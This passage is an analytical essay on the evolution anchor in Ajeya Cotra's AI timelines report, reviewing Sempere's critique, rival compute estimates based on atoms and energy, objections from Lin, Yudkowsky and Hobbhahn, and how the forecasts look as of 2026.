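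Rohin accepted neither as a defence of the bound. To answer the point about the spreadsheet, Rohin imagined a forecast with a single input, N, the number of years until AI arrives. If its creator enters 1,000 and a critic argues for 10, the creator can't reply that the spreadsheet already allows for other values of N.

Rohin's other complaint was that the commenter had changed the subject. Sempere had addressed people who use the anchor to put an upper limit on how long AI could take to develop. The commenter first argued that the limit was sound, then, after objections, argued that it was unimportant. Rohin thought people should finish with one question, or say openly that they are leaving it, before moving to another, because otherwise each exchange adds a new disagreement without settling any. Rohin did agree that the anchor didn't matter, gave it very little weight, and had barely changed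 any forecast because of the post.

Sempere said that the anchor had been an especially forceful argument for taking the risk of catastrophe from AI this century seriously, even for people who were otherwise very sceptical, and that he now found it less forceful. He said he wasn't claiming a decisive victory over people who worry about AI.

The commenter's view of the dispute changed on learning that some people used the anchor to predict AI by 2100. They assumed that computation would keep getting cheaper for many decades, until evolution's total became affordable. The people the commenter knew had used the anchor only as a loose upper limit, so adding six orders of magnitude would hardly have affected them. The commenter thought the others should stop using the anchor to predict a date, but that if they continued, they should account for the environment, which might add a few orders of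 magnitude and delay their date by decades or even centuries. The commenter conceded that, for this use, the surface-area calculation needed closer scrutiny and might prove inadequate.

Cotra's model supports both parts of this agreement. Six extra orders of magnitude of compute would lower her overall probability of transformative AI by 2100 by only about four percentage points. But late in the century, when only economic growth still raises the budget, each extra order of magnitude takes about 78 years to afford, so three would take more than two centuries. The case for ignoring such distant dates has since become stronger, because the discussion, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, now ranges mostly from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

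Even a loose upper limit can affect forecasts for nearer dates, depending on how people use it. If somebody spreads 90% of their probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 1e23 FLOP and the limit, they give a 40% chance that 1e31 FLOP will be enough when the limit is 1e41, and a 30% chance when it is 1e47. In another online discussion of Cotra's report, one participant rejected this kind of reasoning. They argued that we learn almost nothing about whether a cleverer method could manage with 1e30 operations by finding out that brute-force evolution takes 1e43 rather than 1e70. If that is right, neither the environment nor the anchor has any bearing on near-term forecasts.

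A commenter named Stefan questioned one of Sempere's practical conclusions. Later dates for AI favour patient longtermism, the view that people trying to improve the far future should not assume that the critical period is close, but they don't automatically favour saving money to give away later, as the Patient Philanthropy Project plans to do. Stefan quoted Owen Cotton-Barratt, who thought that this depended on the available giving opportunities and guessed that even patient longtermists should currently spend rather than save. Sempere accepted the distinction.

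## Other estimates and critiques, and how the forecast has fared

Sempere hoped someone would work on his two research questions, about how coarse a simulated world could be and how much computation it would take. Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt started on them in 2023, during a two-month mentorship programme, but dropped them after about 20 hours. They had chosen the subject partly because so many people relied on Cotra's report. In a March 2023 survey, only respondents' own judgement ranked above the report as a source for AI timelines.

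They spent five of those hours on the amount of computation. The Earth contains vastly more interacting things than any present-day simulation handles, and they couldn't tell how fast the computation would grow as the interactions multiplied. They spent the other 15 hours on how coarse the simulated world could be. They considered simulating only as much detail as human senses can detect, but this ignores microbes and other organisms that influenced human evolution. They also considered simulating an isolated dome, but conditions inside it would depend on the planet outside, and a smaller world holds fewer animals and so produces fewer mutations. Skipping the long periods when little changed would save computation, but no one knows which periods mattered for intelligence.

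Each of these choices is a guess about what evolution needed, so evolution's success no longer supports the idea that a world built from them would produce intelligence. A very cautious simplification might keep most of that support, but Ahuja and Schmidt had little confidence in any of the cut-offs they considered.

They also point out how uncertain the neural half of the estimate is. Published figures for the human brain range from 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP/s, and Cotra uses 1e15. If the figure for a worm changed in proportion, the evolution anchor could be anywhere from 1e38 to 7e47 FLOP, excluding the compute needed to simulate an environment.

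### Counting atoms and counting energy

Ahuja and Schmidt instead collected other people's criticisms of the anchor and refined one of the alternatives to it. The totals differ so much because they include different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Nervous systems of all animals | 1e41 |
| Meanderingmoose | Atoms in living things and their surroundings | 1e60, printed as 1e70 |
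| Erdil | Operations that the Earth's energy could have powered | 1e45 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain | The same energy, used as efficiently as a human brain uses it | 6e40 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, body | The same energy, used as efficiently as a whole human body uses it | 2e40 |

Meanderingmoose is the author of *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, which argues that natural selection acts on whole organisms in their surroundings and not on neurons in particular. The estimate allows one operation per second for each atom:

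1e28 atoms per person × 1e10 people × 1e6 for other life and the environment = 1e44 atoms

1e44 atoms × 1 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e60 FLOP

The post gives 1e40 atoms and 1e70 operations, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typing error. It also says the result is about 1e30 times larger than Cotra's, but the factors give a result 1e19 times larger.

The 1e60 figure is based on one operation per atom per second, which is far too low for a real simulation of atoms. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, so each atom needs at least 1e15 operations per simulated second, which brings the total to 1e75. Meanderingmoose admits that one operation per second is probably a large underestimate, and sees little reason to think AI developers will ever run into the bound. The post's main conclusion is that people should be less certain about when transformative AI will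 arrive.

Ege Erdil's estimate avoids the question of detail by starting with energy. Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant. The Earth takes in about 4e24 joules a year from the Sun. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes 3e-23 joules, so a year's energy could erase about 1e47 bits.

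Erdil then makes four deductions. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which removes two orders of magnitude. A floating-point operation probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three more. Real physical systems are much less efficient than the limit allows, which removes another four or five, and most of the Sun's energy didn't contribute to evolution, which removes a further two or three. The deductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settles on 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years, which is towards the high end of the range that remains.

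Ahuja and Schmidt replace Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human brain or body. They reason that the average joule reaching the Earth powered less information processing than a joule inside a person, so the result should still be an upper bound. This gives 6e40 FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2e40 using the body's, both below Cotra's figure.

These totals are hard to reconcile with the method. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts gets 5e13 FLOP from each joule. A billion years of the Earth's energy is 4e33 joules, enough for 2e47 FLOP at that rate. Erdil's deduction for unused energy lowers this to between 2e44 and 2e45, close to Erdil's own answer. To reach 6e40, one must assume that only about one joule in three million went into computation, and Ahuja and Schmidt don't explain a deduction that large. Cotra's figure also fits within the energy budget. At the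 brain's efficiency, all the worms in her estimate would together need about 2e11 watts, less than two millionths of what the Earth receives.

Correcting the arithmetic wouldn't answer Sempere's critique, because simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge. Atoms in the soil move without anyone calculating their paths, but a computer has to spend energy on every step. A computer as efficient as the brain would need 2e30 watts, about 5,000 times the output of the Sun, to simulate meanderingmoose's 1e44 atoms at only one operation per second each. The Earth's energy budget therefore limits how much computation evolution could have done, but is very little help in estimating how much a rerun would need.

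### Which brains to search, and how lucky evolution was

In a review of Cotra's report, summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin agrees with Sempere that rerunning evolution would require a simulated environment. She thinks simulating it could take a significant fraction of the total computation, but given the state of virtual reality, she doesn't expect this to hold up progress. She adds that the simulated brains would need bodies, or at least sensors and some means of acting, to connect them to their environment.

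Lin's more original point is about the range of brain designs that evolution searched. Brains have complicated networks with signals running in both directions, and their structure changes during an animal's life. Nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that includes all these features. Lin suggests bounding the search by imagining a program that tries every design in turn, but the number of designs grows quickly, with a hundred independent yes-or-no choices already giving about 1e30.

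More computation allows a more detailed environment, but it can't make up for a badly chosen set of possible designs. If the simulated genes can describe only the kinds of network that researchers used in 2020, and general intelligence needs something else, selection will never produce it. A simulation could avoid this choice by reproducing real DNA and the chemistry that turns it into a brain, but that would bring it closer to the atom-level simulation that meanderingmoose discussed. Karnofsky's argument that a rerun should work because evolution worked depends on somebody having solved this problem.

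The evolution anchor also assumes that evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky. Observers always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Erdil tried to estimate the size of this selection effect using a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's median scenario, a civilisation that expands into space arises on one planet in 1e20, after about six "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available.

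Compensating for that would take far less computation than 1e20 reruns, because one long run is much more useful than many short ones, as the AI researcher John Schulman pointed out. As long as success remains unlikely, the chance of completing six hard steps rises with the sixth power of the time. A run about 2,000 times as long would therefore be about as likely to succeed as 1e20 separate runs, and would add a little over three orders of magnitude to the anchor. With three steps, the low end of Hanson's range, the run would have to be longer, adding nearly seven. Erdil concludes that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor at up to 1e47 FLOP.

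Erdil also gives an argument for making no correction, though it only justifies a smaller one. The argument is that the abilities that matter for general intelligence seem to have evolved in the last 10 million years, whereas Hanson's model puts the last hard step about 300 million years ago, so intelligence would have been fairly easy to evolve after that step. But a rerun of evolution starts with the first neurons, 600 million years ago, so it would still have to get through that step.

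### Critics who expected AI sooner

Other critics thought Cotra's dates were too late. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are less efficient than the methods AI developers use. This is an objection to treating 1e41 FLOP as a likely requirement, but it supports the figure as an upper bound, since a search more efficient than evolution should need less compute.

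The cut changes Cotra's forecast about as little as Sempere's critique does. Spreading the spare seven percentage points across the other five anchors in proportion to their weights raises the chance of transformative AI by 2050 by about three points and moves the median roughly two years earlier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI risk, wanted to discard biological anchors. He argued that progress depends on new paradigms, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He therefore thought it pointless to estimate how much computation 2020 algorithms would need, because transformative AI would not use them. No amount of computation would have made ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as capable as GPT-3. Yudkowsky expected new paradigms to bring transformative AI much sooner than Cotra forecast.

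Carl Shulman and a commenter named Vanessa replied to Yudkowsky that researchers find good algorithms soon after they have enough computation to use them. If so, new ideas would still matter, but their timing would follow the growth in computation that Cotra was forecasting. Lin agreed with Yudkowsky that a more efficient paradigm might be necessary, but she could imagine the breakthroughs taking far more than 30 years. The same doubt about 2020 algorithms can therefore support either much earlier or much later dates.

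Yudkowsky's objection doesn't show that the evolution anchor is wrong as an upper bound. If someone invents a method that needs 1e28 FLOP, then 1e41 FLOP was more than enough, but knowing that would not have helped anyone predict the date.

### The forecast after six years

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, revisited these disputes in 2026 and found that most of Cotra's assumptions had held up better than her critics'. AI improved mainly because developers built enormous data centres, as she expected, and her forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. Improvements in algorithms multiplied the value of computation, as she had modelled. Alexander sees no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

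Cotra's large mistake was to underestimate how fast algorithms would improve. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective computation, which is the amount of computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over six years, that compounds to a factor of about 1.5 million instead of about 2,000.

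Cotra had relied mainly on the AlexNet measurement, which gave a halving time of 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she thought researchers could make progress more easily on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative task. Later research found instead that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more of the easy gains remain. She had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

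Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, had predicted faster algorithmic progress. He had also argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because she used single values for the rates of progress instead of ranges. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as Alexander's current median. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before 2050, although it was the existing paradigm that sped it up. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's updated version of Cotra's model, it predicted human-level AI in 2030.

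The evolution anchor plays almost no part in these critiques or in how the forecast has fared. Alexander gives it as 1e45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but the error doesn't affect his argument that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel and that keeping only the medium horizon anchor would hardly change the forecast. Faster growth does make the anchor look less remote. If effective computation grew 10.7 times a year, it would reach the anchor before 2040, starting from the largest training run of 2019, which was 18 orders of magnitude smaller. More than half of that growth comes from larger and longer training runs, so it can't continue for long unless someone keeps funding them.

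Cotra has shortened her own forecast several times. By 2022 her median was 2040. In a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she expected that within a couple of years AI systems would be able to make some progress in AI research without humans. She expected that a couple of years later, removing the AI systems would slow research more than removing the people, and that within another year the people would only slow it down. These steps would take about five years in total, ending around 2031.

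Even Cotra's short-range predictions have proved too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her January 2026 forecast of the longest software tasks AI could complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March, the best estimate of what AI could already do had risen from about five hours to about 12, though with a very wide margin of error.

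In November Cotra argued that AI was speeding up its own development. METR, the evaluation organisation where she works, had found that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Progress also depends on computation for training and experiments, so she estimates that AI must be making researchers' labour about ten times as productive to account for this. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if this acceleration compounds.

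Some forecasts are later, and the dates depend heavily on what people are asked to predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that prediction markets and models based on computation now centre on the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers it cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

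### Training runs far below the anchor

Current training runs are tiny compared with the evolution anchor. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models of their time, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. This figure includes reinforcement learning, the training stage after learning to predict text, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Even a model trained with ten times as much compute, 1e27 FLOP, would be 14 orders of magnitude below the anchor.

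By Cotra's estimate, evolution used 1e26 FLOP every ten seconds, yet developers have used that much compute to train models that write software and speed up AI research. These models are much better evidence than AlphaStar that developers can use compute more efficiently than evolution did, because their abilities are far more general than skill at one game.

The raw gap of 15 orders of magnitude overstates the difference, though, because Cotra's anchor is an amount of computation used with 2020 algorithms, and algorithms have improved about threefold each year since. After six years, 1e26 FLOP is equivalent to roughly 7e28 FLOP in 2020. This narrows the gap to about 12 orders of magnitude and puts current models above the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 but well below the short horizon anchor's 1e31.

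None of these models is transformative in Cotra's sense, since the world economy is not doubling every two and a half years. A model might be able to do most research and office work for some time before the economy grew that fast, because factories, power stations and robots take time to build. The amount of computation that would be enough for transformative AI is therefore still unknown, though forecasters now expect it to be far below 1e41 FLOP.

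Sempere's objection is even further from being tested. If developers reach transformative AI with 1e28 or 1e30 FLOP, Cotra's 1e41 will have been enough, even if rerunning evolution in a detailed world would have taken 1e50. They will have succeeded by training on text, computer code and tasks with checkable answers, which won't show how much of a world must be simulated for natural selection to produce intelligence.
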